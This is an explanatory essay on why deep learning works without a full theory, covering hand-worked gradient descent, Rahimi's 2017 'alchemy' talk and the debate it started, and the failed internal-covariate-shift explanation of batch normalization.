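# Building deep learning systems without understanding why they work

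## How neural networks are made, and what it would mean to understand one

Deep learning trains a computer to do a task from examples, without anyone writing down the rules. Chatbots, machine translation, face recognition and the best Go programs all depend on it. Each uses an artificial neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic that turns one list of numbers into another. The input might be the pixels of a photograph or a stretch of text encoded as numbers, and the output might be the probability that the photograph shows a cat or that the next word is "the". People have become very good at building these networks but are much worse at explaining why they work, and in 2017 two researchers compared their own field to alchemy. How much that complaint matters depends on what kind of explanation is missing, which requires knowing how a network is made.

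A neural network's output depends on its parameters, or weights, which are adjustable numbers that multiply the values passing through it. A large language model has billions or even trillions of them, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand*, and nobody knows how to choose good values in advance. So the builders start with random values and improve them. They measure how wrong the network's outputs are with a number called the loss, and the standard procedure for reducing it is gradient descent. This procedure calculates whether raising or lowering each parameter would reduce the loss, changes all the parameters slightly in those directions, and repeats.

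### One parameter, by hand

The smallest possible case has a single parameter w and the formula y = wx. Suppose there is one training example, in which x is 2 and the right answer is 6. Then w should be 3, and gradient descent reaches that value in steps.

Let the loss be the squared error, (2w − 6)². By ordinary calculus its slope is 8w − 24: that is how fast the loss rises as w rises. The rule for each step is

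new w = old w − (learning rate × slope)

where the learning rate sets how far the parameter moves. Take a learning rate of 0.05 and start at w = 0. The slope there is −24, so w goes up by 0.05 × 24, to 1.2. At 1.2 the slope is −14.4, so w goes up by another 0.72, to 1.92.

| Step | w | Output for x = 2 | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 36 |
| 1 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 12.96 |
| 2 | 1.92 | 3.84 | 4.67 |
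| 3 | 2.352 | 4.704 | 1.68 |
| 10 | 2.982 | 5.964 | 0.001 |

Every step removes two-fifths of the remaining distance to 3, so w never quite arrives but comes as close as anyone could want.

The learning rate of 0.05 was a choice. Builders call a setting that they fix before training a hyperparameter; the size of the network is another. With a learning rate of 0.125, the first step takes w exactly to 3. With 0.25, w alternates between 0 and 6 forever. With 0.3, the swings grow, taking w to 7.2, then −2.88, then 11.23. Here a line of algebra shows that any learning rate above 0 and below 0.25 is safe. Builders of large networks have seldom been able to calculate the safe range this way. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) are optimistic about finding a theory, but concede that people still train networks with methods they found largely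 by trial and error.

Builders want a program that does well on examples that played no part in training, which is called generalization. A low training loss doesn't guarantee it. With w = 3, the program has zero loss on its one training example (x = 2, y = 6), and it gives 30 for x = 10. That is correct if the true rule is "multiply by three". But "add four" fits the training example just as well, and if that is the true rule, the right answer is 14.

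### From one parameter to a language model

A real network has many layers of multiplication and addition, with a simple bend (a nonlinear function) between them, but the update rule above still applies to every parameter at once. Simon and colleagues list four ingredients that define a deep learning system: the architecture (the layout of the arithmetic), the data, the task (expressed by the loss), and the learning rule, with its starting values and hyperparameters. In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) note that fewer than 100 lines of code are enough to define a network that can learn to recognize objects.

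Builders make a language model in two main stages. In the first, pretraining, the network learns to predict the next word in snippets from an enormous body of text. For each snippet, it outputs a probability for every possible next word, and the loss is low if the actual next word had a high probability. The loss is usually the negative logarithm of that probability, so it is 0.69 for a probability of 50% and 4.6 for a probability of 1%. The training algorithm then adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the loss, and the cycle repeats trillions of times.

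Pretraining produces a model that can continue almost any text but is not yet a useful assistant. Developers therefore train it further on the behavior they want, which is called post-training. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026), which covers an open model with 16 billion parameters, divides post-training into supervised fine-tuning (the model learns from sample answers), preference optimization (it learns from pairs of answers, one of them marked as better) and reinforcement learning (outputs that score well become more likely). The same team also ran two intermediate stages between pretraining and post-training, so describing the process as two stages is a simplification. Every stage adjusts the same set of parameters, starting from the values the previous stage produced. Improvements in capability increasingly come from post-training, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report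 2026*, a news account of the International AI Safety Report.

None of this is hidden in principle, though companies keep the parameters and data of their best models private for commercial reasons. The Instella team published the weights from every major stage, along with the data mixtures, code and settings. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) documents a Swiss model whose makers released the code, intermediate checkpoints and all the training data. With enough computers, anyone could rerun such a training process and write out a version of the table above with billions of columns. The rules that govern training are known, but their consequences are hard to work out, so Simon and colleagues hold that complexity, much more than opacity, is the obstacle to a theory.

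Adding just one more parameter makes the individual values hard to interpret. If the formula is y = uvx, training succeeds whenever u times v equals 3, so u and v may end up at 1 and 3, 2 and 1.5, or −6 and −0.5, depending on where they started. Someone who knows that u = 2 knows nothing about what the program does until they also know v. In a large model, billions of parameters depend on each other in this way, with nonlinear functions between them, so a complete printout of their values is close to useless as an account of what the model has learned.

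Neuroscientists took an early interest in this because many of them hoped complete data about a brain would add up to an understanding of it. *On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience* (2015) discussed artificial networks for which researchers know every connection, the activity of every neuron, the learning rule and the entire training history, but still have to ask what it would mean to understand them. Lillicrap and Kording write that the students they teach come away understanding the training code, but that nobody they know can explain, except by pointing at the weights, how a trained network picks one Go move over another.

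Lillicrap and Kording argue that understanding a neural network requires a compact description of it, and that there may not be one. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules will never lose. No similarly short list is known for Go, despite centuries of instructional books. Attempts to compress networks that sort photographs into the categories of ImageNet, a standard test set, did not get below about 100,000 free parameters, and people could not make sense of even the compressed versions. The paper attributes this to the complexity of the world. Knowing about balloons, for example, means knowing that they are rubber or foil, that children and clowns hold them, and that there is a famous song about red ones, and no formula would generate that list. Lillicrap and Kording leave open the possibility that someone will find a useful intermediate language for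 describing trained networks. Simon and colleagues are betting that there are regularities beneath the complexity, at least in the training process.

Engineers knew what the numbers in older AI programs were for. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give the example of Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov, in *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They write that Deep Blue's engineers could have told you what each number in it meant and roughly what would happen if you changed it, because they had put it there for a purpose. In a neural network, gradient descent sets the numbers by keeping changes that lower the loss, without anyone choosing what each number is for.

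### Three questions that are easy to confuse

"Why does it work?" can mean at least three things when the subject is a neural network.

- Why does training succeed? That is, why does this procedure, with these settings, arrive at parameters that give a low loss and also generalize?
- What does this particular trained model compute? What steps lead from its input to its output?
- How will the model behave under new conditions, or after its builders make it more capable? New conditions here include any distribution shift, meaning a difference between the situations in which people trained or tested the system and those in which they use it.

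Answering one of these questions doesn't necessarily answer the others, as the one-parameter program shows. For x = 2, the algebra proves that any positive learning rate below 0.25 will bring w to the right value, whatever the right answer y is. Someone could know from this proof exactly why training succeeds without knowing whether the finished program triples its input or halves it. Someone told only that w = 3 would know exactly what the program computes, but not whether gradient descent or a lucky guess produced the 3.

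It is possible to forecast a model's behavior without a theory of training or a look inside the model. A company that has logged a million conversations between its chatbot and its customers can estimate quite well how often the chatbot will misquote the refund policy next week, as long as that week's customers resemble earlier ones.

An analysis of what one model computes may not apply to a larger successor, because training the successor produces a new set of parameters. Even a single model is hard to predict on prompts that nobody has tried, though one can easily run it to see what it does with a given prompt. The International AI Safety Report, as quoted in Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published*, states that how and why models acquire new capabilities is often difficult to predict, "even for developers".

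Simon and colleagues similarly divide the study of deep learning into physics, biology and psychology. The physics is the theory of the training process. The biology is interpretability, which tries to find out what a trained network computes by examining its internal numbers. The psychology covers a model's capabilities, personality and goals. They expect that people will need all three, and they place their own work, the physics, furthest from the psychology. That is a fair admission, since most of the public argument about AI is about behavior.

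### Know-how and mechanism

Builders who cannot explain why a neural network works still know a great deal about how to make one. Martin Wattenberg, a language model researcher at Harvard, told Quanta Magazine that the work is like growing tomatoes, because a gardener can plant, water and weed successfully without knowing how a tomato plant works.

*Knowing How and Knowing That*, by the philosopher Gilbert Ryle (1945), is the classic defence of this sort of competence. Ryle complained that philosophers treated all knowledge as knowledge *that* something is the case, and either ignored knowing *how* to do things or tried to reduce it to facts. But a clever cook may never have considered any general proposition about what heat does to eggs, and memorizing every such proposition doesn't guarantee a good omelette. Ryle wrote that "Rules, like birds, must live before they can be stuffed," meaning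 that the practice comes first and people extract the principles from it afterwards.

Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson disagree, arguing that knowing how to do something is a kind of knowing that something is true, which the skilled person grasps in a practical way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* reviews the dispute. In *Knowing how, knowing that, knowing technology*, Norström (2015) argues that technology gives strong reasons to keep the two kinds of knowledge separate. One is that people acquire technical know-how through training, which Norström thinks Stanley and Williamson have trouble explaining. Neither side denies that the cook can make the omelette without knowing chemistry.

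The argument about deep learning depends on a contrast between know-how and mechanistic understanding. Know-how, in the broad sense used here, is the ability to make something work reliably, with or without an account of why it works. Mechanistic understanding is knowledge of the parts and processes that produce a result, good enough to predict what would happen if someone changed them. This contrast differs somewhat from Ryle's distinction between knowing how and knowing that, because builders also know plenty of facts, for instance that a certain learning rate suits networks of a certain size. Such a fact is knowledge-that, but it is still a recipe, since it tells builders what to do without explaining why it works.

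According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015), philosophers of science broadly agree that a mechanism consists of parts whose organized activities are responsible for some phenomenon. James Woodward also requires a model of a mechanism to show how the output would change if someone altered the components. Such an explanation can describe how a capacity developed or how it works. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of memory, where one can ask how children develop the capacity to recall events or how a person encodes an event. For a neural network, the corresponding questions are why training succeeded and what the model computes.

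It is possible to predict what a system will do without understanding it. A falling barometer predicts a storm, but pushing the needle down doesn't cause rain. The ideal gas law gives the volume of a heated balloon without mentioning molecules. It fails at high pressure, and nothing in the law itself shows that it will. The molecular account does predict this failure, because the space the molecules take up starts to matter when the gas is compressed enough.

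Knowing how a system works lets us predict its behavior in new cases more reliably than a record of its past behavior does. Suppose a tester tries a program on every whole number from 1 to 100 and finds that it always triples its input. The tester would naturally guess that it returns 3,000 for 1,000. Someone who opens the program and finds only a multiplication by 3 can be sure the guess is right. If they also find a line that returns zero for any input above 500, they can be sure the guess is wrong, though no test up to 100 would have revealed this.

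Nobody will examine every part of something as large as a language model, but they may not have to. A mechanism is always the mechanism of a particular phenomenon, so there could be a short description of how a network does one thing even if Lillicrap and Kording are right that no short description of the whole network exists. Carrying a result over to a new case doesn't require a complete match either. The philosopher Daniel Steel, writing about inferences from one population or species to another, argues that researchers can compare the two mechanisms at a few key points instead of tracing them from end to end.

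An explanation has to identify the right mechanism. Philosophers distinguish an account of how parts could produce a result from an account of how they actually do. An account of the first kind can be persuasive and fit all the known facts but still be false. To test it, researchers have to change the part in question and check whether the result changes as the account implies.

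## The 2017 alchemy talk and the replies to it

The comparison with alchemy comes from a speech that Ali Rahimi, a researcher at Google, gave in December 2017 at the machine learning conference NIPS (now NeurIPS). He was accepting the conference's "test of time" award on behalf of himself and Ben Recht, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, for a paper they had written ten years earlier. He began with the paper's history as an example of what researchers should do when a method works better than their own theory allows.

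### A method that worked too well

The paper, *Random Features for Large-Scale Kernel Machines*, offered a faster way to train kernel machines, which were then a popular alternative to neural networks. A kernel machine classifies a new example by its similarity to the training examples, measured with a formula called a kernel. The usual training method computes the similarity of every pair of training examples, so 100,000 examples require a table of 10 billion numbers.

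Rahimi and Recht got rid of the table. In the best-known version of their method, the computer picks D random pairs of ω and b, and calculates cos(ω·x + b) for each pair and each example x. Training leaves ω and b fixed and only finds a good weighted sum of the D cosines, which is quick. Their justification was that the cosines approximate the kernel. Multiplying two examples' matching cosines, averaging the products and doubling the result gives a number close to the examples' similarity.

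An average of D random numbers has a typical error proportional to 1/√D, so getting within about 0.01 of the kernel takes about 10,000 cosines. Rahimi told the audience that the theory required tens of thousands and that the bound was tight, so no better proof could lower the number. Yet the method worked with a few hundred. So few cosines had to approximate the kernel poorly, but the classifier was still good, so the stated reason for its success couldn't be right.

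Two papers from 2008 gave a better reason. In *Weighted Sums of Random Kitchen Sinks*, Rahimi and Recht (2008) analyzed the random functions as a shallow neural network, no longer as a stand-in for a kernel. They bounded the network's error on new examples in terms of the size of the dataset and the number of random functions. *Uniform Approximation of Functions with Random Bases* examined how well sums of random functions can approximate other functions.

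### What Rahimi meant by alchemy

Rahimi then said that machine learning had become alchemy. According to Synced's *LeCun vs Rahimi*, he credited alchemists with metallurgy, glass-making and various medications, and he counted programs that play Go or recognize voices as real achievements too. But alchemists also believed they could make gold from base metals, and scientists had to dismantle 2,000 years of alchemical theory to get to modern chemistry.

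Rahimi said that alchemy was fine for a photo-sharing service, but that the field was now building systems that govern health care and public debate. He wanted those systems to be based on knowledge that people could check.

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had already compared AI to alchemy in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a 1965 report for the RAND Corporation. Rahimi objected to methods that succeeded for reasons nobody knew, but Dreyfus was criticizing programs with hand-written rules, which their programmers understood and which he expected to fall short of human intelligence. He thought early successes on easy problems had misled these programmers, much as alchemists who could distill quicksilver from what looked like dirt expected to make gold next. He argued that people tolerate ambiguity and pick out what is essential in a situation, and he doubted that a digital computer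 following rules could do the same.

### The network that gradient descent could not fit

Rahimi spent much of the talk on gradient descent. His main example was the simplest network with more than one layer, which multiplies the input x by a matrix W₂ and then by another matrix W₁, with no nonlinear function in between. It is trained to reproduce y = Ax, where A is a fixed matrix. It can do this with zero loss, using any W₁ and W₂ whose product W₁W₂ is A.

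The matrix A in the talk had a condition number of 10²⁰. A matrix's condition number is the most it stretches any input divided by the least it stretches any input. A matrix that doubles everything has a condition number of 1, while one that multiplies the first coordinate by 100,000 and leaves the second alone has a condition number of 100,000.

That last matrix is bad enough to show the problem. Suppose the network learns each of the two multipliers, 100,000 and 1, as a product of two parameters, like u and v in the formula y = uvx. Call the right value of a product a, and suppose u and v are roughly equal and already close to giving it. A little calculus shows that each step of gradient descent multiplies the remaining error by about

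1 − (4 × learning rate × a)

For a = 100,000, the learning rate has to stay below 0.000005 or the error will grow. A rate of 0.0000025 removes nearly all the error in one step. For a = 1, the same rate removes only one part in 100,000 of the error per step, so 97% remains after 3,000 steps. On a graph, the loss drops sharply and then looks flat, so someone watching could easily conclude that training had finished.

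The Levenberg-Marquardt method, a much older technique for fitting curves, avoids this. At each step it calculates how small changes in the parameters would affect the outputs, solves for the changes that would cancel the remaining errors, and moves part of the way there. If it moves a fifth of the way, both errors shrink by about a fifth, whatever their size. But the equations involve every parameter at once, and nobody can solve them directly for a network with billions of parameters.

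Rahimi and Recht released their code as a notebook, *Gradient Descent Doesn't Find a Local Minimum in a Two Layer Linear Net*. It runs plain gradient descent at four learning rates and Adam, a popular variant that adapts the step size for each parameter, at four more. The loss falls by a few orders of magnitude and then stalls above zero. More data doesn't help, because the data already determine the answer and the training method fails to reach it.

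The example's condition number of 10²⁰ is extreme, since ordinary double-precision arithmetic keeps only about 16 digits. A colleague raised this objection after the talk, and a few days later Rahimi and Recht replied in *An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017) that 10⁵ produces similar behavior. Someone else reran the experiment with a different setup in *The failure of gradient descent*. With a condition number of 3 or 4, gradient descent converged in about 20 passes through the data, though to a higher loss than Newton's method, which also uses the curvature of the loss. With much worse conditioning, gradient descent needed ever smaller learning rates and slowed down, as the arithmetic above would suggest.

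Depth can slow gradient descent even when the target is a single number, for which conditioning isn't an issue. Shamir (2018), in *Exponential Convergence Time of Gradient Descent for One-Dimensional Deep Linear Neural Networks*, studied networks that are the product of k parameters. The number of steps gradient descent needs to converge grows exponentially with k, given standard random starting values and mild assumptions about the loss.

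A more serious objection is that nobody uses networks like these. Builders adjust a design until gradient descent can train it, and they throw away the designs that stall. *An Addendum to Alchemy* says the models are "simply selected to work well with backprop", meaning gradient descent. A faster training method can also do worse on new examples. So the demonstration is poor evidence that training fails in practice. I think it matters for the field's explanations instead, because it shows that gradient descent has no general power to find good answers. An explanation of why it finds them in real networks therefore has to account for the networks as well.

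In another of the talk's examples, a change in how the software rounded numbers made a team's training run fail. A colleague traced the failure to a setting in Adam that the new rounding turned from 0.999 into 1, which caused divisions by zero. Rahimi and Recht conceded that this was an ordinary software bug, but they stood by two other cases in which adding the same numbers in a different order drastically changed the result of training. Rahimi also said that nobody understood batch normalization, a technique used throughout deep learning.

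### LeCun's reply

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who then ran AI research at Facebook, answered the next day in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*. He called the comparison to alchemy insulting and, more importantly, wrong. He wrote that understanding is good, but so is inventing new methods and even new tricks. He argued that inventions have almost always come before the theory that explains them, and his examples included the telescope and the steam engine. He thought this was because theorists left to themselves study simple things and take up a complicated one only once it has practical importance.

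LeCun also thought the talk was dangerous because, in his view, a preference for methods with proofs had led the field to abandon neural networks for more than ten years, despite ample evidence that they worked. The loss of a neural network is non-convex, meaning it can have many separate valleys, and going downhill from a random start may not lead to the lowest. Researchers could prove that training a kernel machine would reach the bottom, because its loss is shaped like a single bowl. His list of what people did instead of working on neural networks includes "1957-style random feature methods", a dig at the paper that had just won the award.

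LeCun lived through this, so his testimony deserves weight, but missing proofs were probably not the only cause. Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, considers faster hardware and large datasets crucial to deep learning's later success, and researchers in the 1990s had neither.

LeCun compared the preference for provable methods to searching for lost car keys under a street light when you know you dropped them somewhere else. The computer scientist Boaz Barak took up the image in a blog post, *Looking for car keys under the streetlight*. He agreed that nobody should hold back a useful algorithm because it doesn't fit a theory. But for someone who wants to understand the terrain, he wrote, it makes sense to start where the light is and work outward. Barak teaches cryptography, and he often compares the field before Claude Shannon, and before Whitfield Diffie and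 Martin Hellman, to alchemy. Theory did more in cryptography than explain existing codes, since Diffie and Hellman's work let two strangers agree on a secret key over a line that anyone could tap.

### What they disagreed about

Rahimi replied within hours in *Response to Yann LeCun*. "Math for math's sake won't help," he wrote. He thought the problem was teaching. Experts like LeCun had built their intuitions by running more experiments than almost anyone else, while newcomers saw only whole models that worked as if by magic. He wanted the experts to pass on what they knew as simple experiments and theorems about small building blocks. He agreed that alchemical methods are important and speed everyone up.

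*An Addendum to Alchemy* makes clear that Rahimi and Recht wanted better experiments more than mathematics. Their model was the physicist who runs a controlled experiment to explain something puzzling. They were partly to blame for the misunderstanding, because Rahimi had spoken of the "rigor police" and named four theorists. They admit in the addendum that the phrase, by which they had meant the inner voice that asks whether an explanation goes deep enough, backfired.

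Much of LeCun's reply therefore addressed a demand that Rahimi hadn't made. Rahimi's work on random features had followed the order LeCun preferred, with the method in 2007 and the explanation in 2008. They did disagree about how asking for explanations would affect progress. According to Matthew Hutson's article *Has artificial intelligence become alchemy?* (2018), LeCun later told *Science* that shifting too much effort toward core understanding could slow innovation. Rahimi thought the shortage of explanations was already slowing down everyone who lacked an expert's intuition.

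They also differed on whether simple explanations exist, a question nobody could settle by argument in 2017. Synced reported that LeCun agreed with Rahimi about teaching but warned that there may be no simple theorems specific to neural networks. Physicists, for comparison, have no general formula for the motion of three bodies under gravity and have to calculate it step by step.

LeCun's reply does not address health care or public debate, where Rahimi had the stronger case. Even if inventions usually come before theory, that doesn't justify putting every invention to every use before the theory arrives.

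### Arguments about evidence

Much of the later discussion was about what counts as evidence that a method works. Ferenc Huszár, a machine learning researcher, wrote in *Alchemy, Rigour and Engineering* (2017) that he was comfortable with methods nobody could justify, but that nobody should feel good about a paper with sloppy evaluation. In his experience, a new deep learning idea fails over and over until it suddenly works, often without anyone knowing which change made it work. The researcher then reports the best run. If each of 20 independent variants of a worthless idea has a 5% chance of looking like an improvement by luck, there is a 64% chance that at least one will.

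Huszár had also found theoretical flaws in published methods, and people had answered that the methods worked well in practice. When he criticized scheduled sampling, a way to train networks that generate sequences, they told him it must be correct because it had won a benchmark competition. He replied that it is still a problem if a method works for reasons other than the stated ones. Rahimi and Recht had taken the same view of their own method, which used a few hundred cosines.

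Rahimi discussed evidence in *Winner's Curse? On Pace, Progress, and Empirical Rigor* (2018), written with D. Sculley, Jasper Snoek and Alex Wiltschko. The title refers to auctions, where the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the prize. Similarly, a method that tops a benchmark may have won through luck or because it was tuned more carefully than its rivals. Hutson reported that Rahimi and his collaborators presented examples of the alchemy problem and remedies for it in Vancouver that April. One remedy is the ablation study, in which researchers remove the parts of a system one at a time to see what each contributes. Another is to break a score down and check whether a gain in one area hides a loss in another.

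Zachary Lipton and Jacob Steinhardt were more concerned with how researchers write. In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018), they criticized papers that present speculation as explanation or credit a new design for gains that came from tuning hyperparameters. They also objected to mathematics that impresses readers without clarifying anything, and to loose or suggestive use of technical terms.

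Recht now thinks some of these worries are exaggerated. In *metascience of pull requests* (2025), he argues that nobody would have built anything if machine learning researchers had obeyed classical statistics, and that the harm from testing many hypotheses without correction is "wildly overstated". He credits progress to shared data, code that any skeptic can rerun, and open competition. The only rule he wants is a stronger norm of openness, because outsiders who experiment on a company's secret model learn little about why it behaves as it does.

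His argument is a good answer to the worry that benchmark winners are flukes, at least where the code and data are public. But it doesn't address Huszár's other complaint, because rerunning the code will show that scheduled sampling works without showing whether its inventors were right about why.

### From engineering versus science to three kinds of rigor

In 2022 another major conference, ICML, held a formal debate on whether engineering or science would drive most progress toward AI. Kyunghyun Cho gave the opening speech for the science side and published it as *My opening statement at the ICML 2022 Debate*. He traced next-word prediction, the basis of language models, to a paper Claude Shannon wrote around 1950.

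Cho's best example is the shortcut connection. Gradient descent has to pass information about errors backward through the layers of a network. If each layer halves this signal, less than a millionth of it is left after 20 layers. Sepp Hochreiter and Yoshua Bengio analyzed the problem mathematically in the early 1990s. After years of further work, researchers settled on connections that let the signal skip layers, and nearly all modern networks have them. Researchers designed this fix for a fault they had diagnosed, which is evidence against the idea that deep learning is all trial and error. Cho also predicted that engineering would "very soon" reach a point where only science could show how to proceed. Models have improved enormously since then, and their training still begins with next-word prediction, so that point has not come as soon as he predicted, unless it was the growing use of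 reinforcement learning.

The word "alchemy" has stuck. Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon University gave a 2024 keynote called *Is this really science? A lukewarm defense of alchemy*, and the Poggio Lab at MIT has called for a move from alchemy to chemistry. Nguyen, who works at Google DeepMind, asks why the label attaches to deep learning when medicine and neuroscience also lack complete explanations. His answer starts from a division of rigor into three kinds. Conceptual rigor means clear terms, epistemic rigor means sound scientific knowledge, and operational rigor means systems that perform reliably in use. (A rival scheme, *Rigor in AI* (2025), has six parts and is more concerned with responsible research.)

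Nguyen argues that operational rigor takes the place of theory in deep learning, whereas in aircraft engineering it rests on theory. Builders can measure a system's performance and train directly against that measurement, so they can improve the system without knowing how it works. He doesn't think AI has to be like this. The rule-based programs that Dreyfus attacked were easy to follow but performed badly outside narrow settings, roughly the opposite of deep learning systems.

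Nguyen gives two reasons why deep learning seems more alchemical than other sciences. The first is that researchers often can't tell whether to look for the cause of a behavior in single neurons, the interaction of layers, the training process or the data, whereas a biologist usually knows whether a question is about cells or molecules. The second is that the features a network learns have no obvious meaning. The first reason seems stronger, because neuroscientists also struggle to say what the activity of a group of neurons means, yet their field isn't usually called alchemy.

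The framework is most useful for showing that the need for understanding depends on the goal. Nguyen thinks benchmarks and scaling may be enough to make AI more capable, because people can measure capability and optimize for it. He thinks they are not enough for alignment, which means making AI systems act in line with human values, because that requires knowing whether a system will keep to its intended objectives in conditions it wasn't trained on. Rahimi made a similar point about health care, and Nguyen extends it to much more powerful systems.

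Recht helped write the talk, but he now sounds less sympathetic to its argument. In 2017 he and Rahimi regretted that experiment had come to mean beating benchmarks. In *Benchmarking Culture* (2026), Recht writes that machine learning "has no foundation beyond evaluation". He means this as a description, not a complaint, and he applauds the field's honesty about being a competition. The *2026 ICML Tutorial* on optimization quotes him as doubting that optimization theory "helps us do anything". The tutorial's review of training methods partly supports him. Adam and its close relatives remain very hard to beat, and a 2025 comparison found that newer methods had smaller advantages than their inventors claimed, and that these advantages shrank as models grew.

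In *Learning Abstractions* (2026), a conversation with James Manyika of Google, LeCun says that building advanced machine intelligence is "still a scientific question" that scaling and engineering resources won't answer. He is asking for new ideas about how to build machines and says little about explaining the ones that exist, so the remark is less of a concession to Rahimi than it sounds. In the same conversation, he welcomes scientific models that predict accurately without explaining anything.

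## Batch normalization: a method that works and an explanation that failed

When Rahimi said that nobody understood batch normalization, the technique was less than three years old and already standard. Ioffe and Szegedy (2015) introduced it in *Batch Normalization* and proposed an explanation of why it works, which most people who adopted the method accepted. A few months after Rahimi's talk, a group at MIT tested the explanation and found evidence against it, although the method still worked.

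### Normalizing four numbers by hand

Builders usually train a network on a small batch of examples at a time, so each activation (a number computed inside the network) has one value per example. Suppose the batch is four photographs and one activation takes the values 3, 9, 11 and 17. Batch normalization replaces these values in four steps.

1. Find the mean, μ. Here it is 10.
2. Find the standard deviation, σ. The distances from the mean are −7, −1, 1 and 7, their squares average 25, and the square root of 25 is 5.
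3. Subtract μ from each value and divide by σ. This gives −1.4, −0.2, 0.2 and 1.4.
4. Multiply by a number γ and add a number β. If γ is 2 and β is 1, the results are −1.8, 0.6, 1.4 and 3.8.

As a formula,

y = γ × (x − μ) / √(σ² + ε) + β

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Gradient descent trains γ and β along with the weights. With γ = 5 and β = 10 they would restore the original four values, so the network can still represent anything it could represent before.

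If an earlier layer doubles all four values, or adds 100 to each, step 3 still gives the same answer. The result for one photograph depends on the others in its batch. The value 11 became 0.2 here, but it would be negative in a batch with a mean of 12. Ioffe and Szegedy found that this variation helped generalization. After training, the software uses fixed averages in place of μ and σ, so a photograph gets the same answer whatever else is in the batch.

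Some of Ioffe and Szegedy's reasoning was sound. In early experiments, they normalized activations outside the gradient calculation, and the models diverged. They worked out that gradient descent could keep raising a bias term that the normalization then subtracted, so the bias grew without limit while the loss stayed the same. They fixed this by making the normalization part of the network, so that the gradient takes it into account.

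### What Ioffe and Szegedy thought they were fixing

Each layer takes its inputs from the layer before it, and gradient descent changes all the layers at once, so a layer's inputs change while it is adapting to them. Ioffe and Szegedy called this internal covariate shift, which they defined as the change in the distribution of a network's activations caused by changes in its parameters during training. They expected a layer to learn faster if the mean and spread of its inputs stayed fixed.

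They were especially concerned about networks that use the sigmoid, a nonlinear function whose slope is 0.25 at zero but only about 0.00005 at 10. If the shift pushes activations to where the sigmoid is flat, almost no information about errors reaches the earlier layers.

Batch normalization made training much faster. Ioffe and Szegedy trained versions of Inception, Google's image classifier, on ImageNet and counted the training steps each needed to reach 72.2% accuracy, the original model's highest accuracy.

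| Version | Steps to 72.2% | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 31.0 million | 72.2% |
| Batch normalization added | 13.3 million | 72.7% |
| Also 5 times the learning rate, and other changes | 2.1 million | 73.0% |
| Also 30 times the learning rate, and other changes | 2.7 million | 74.8% |

The third row is the result given in their abstract, 14 times fewer training steps. Normalization alone accounts for a factor of 2.3. The rest came from a higher learning rate and several smaller changes, such as dropping other techniques against overfitting. But the original network couldn't have used that learning rate, because its parameters grew until they overflowed. *BatchNorm ten years on* (kyscg, 2025), a blogger's notes on a later talk by Ioffe, reports that normalization cut the training time from thirty days to fifteen, and higher learning rates then cut it to three.

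The evidence for the explanation was much weaker. Ioffe and Szegedy trained a small network to recognize handwritten digits, with and without batch normalization, and plotted the inputs to one typical unit over 50,000 steps. With normalization, the inputs were steadier and the accuracy was higher, but the experiment didn't show that the steadier inputs caused the higher accuracy.

### The 2018 test

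To separate the effect of normalization from the effect of reducing the shift, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2018) kept the normalization and brought back the shift in *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?* They trained VGG, a standard image network, on a collection of small photographs called CIFAR-10 for 15,000 steps in batches of 128. Without data augmentation (training on altered copies of the photographs), the network scored 83% on new photographs with batch normalization and 80% without.

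They then trained a third version, adding random noise to the activations right after each normalization layer and changing the distribution of the noise at every step. Normalization had set the mean to 0 and the spread to 1, and the noise, with settings of 0.5 for the mean and 1.25 for the spread, undid that. The inputs to the following layers were now less stable than in the network without normalization. If batch normalization worked by keeping those inputs stable, most of its benefit should have disappeared.

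The network with noisy batch normalization trained nearly as well as the one with ordinary batch normalization, and much better than the plain one. When Santurkar and colleagues added the same amount of noise to the plain network, it failed to train. So the noise was strong enough to matter, and shifting inputs can hurt a network that lacks normalization. But the experiment rules out the explanation that batch normalization helps by preventing the shift.

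A defender could reply that mean and spread are the wrong measures. Ioffe and Szegedy never said how to measure the change in a distribution, as Lipton and Steinhardt complained in their paper on bad habits in machine learning scholarship. Santurkar and colleagues therefore tried a second definition, closer to the original intuition. They calculated the gradient for one layer before and after updating all the earlier layers, and took the difference.

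The two-parameter formula y = uvx illustrates this. Let x be 1 and the right answer 3, so the loss is (uv − 3)², and start with u and v both at 1. The slope for u is −4. One step with a learning rate of 0.05 moves v, the earlier layer, to 1.2. With u still at 1, its slope is now −4.32, so the shift is 0.32. By this measure, networks with batch normalization often had more internal covariate shift than networks without it. In a 25-layer network with no nonlinear functions, the plain version had almost no shift. The normalized version trained far better, even though its gradients before and after the earlier layers were updated were almost unrelated.

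### A smoother loss, and other candidates

Santurkar and colleagues proposed that batch normalization makes the loss smoother. A gradient descent step relies on the slope at one point, so if the slope changes a lot over the step, the step may increase the loss. They measured how much the gradient changed along the direction of each step, and early in training it changed less in normalized networks than in plain ones, by a factor of close to 100.

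They also proved a result about a single normalized layer. Let g be the list of slopes of the loss with respect to the m values of one activation in a batch, and ĝ the same list after adding batch normalization. Then

‖ĝ‖² ≤ (γ²/σ²) × (‖g‖² − S²/m − C²/m)

where S is the sum of the slopes and C is the sum of each slope times its normalized value. S measures how far the loss favors moving the whole batch up or down, and C how far it favors stretching the batch. Normalization cancels both kinds of movement, so those parts of the slope drop out. For a batch of four with slopes 1, 1, 1 and 1, ‖g‖² is 4, S²/m is also 4, and nothing is left. The factor in front can be larger than 1 if the spread σ is smaller than γ, in which case the formula doesn't guarantee a gentler slope, but Santurkar and colleagues report that σ tends to be large in practice.

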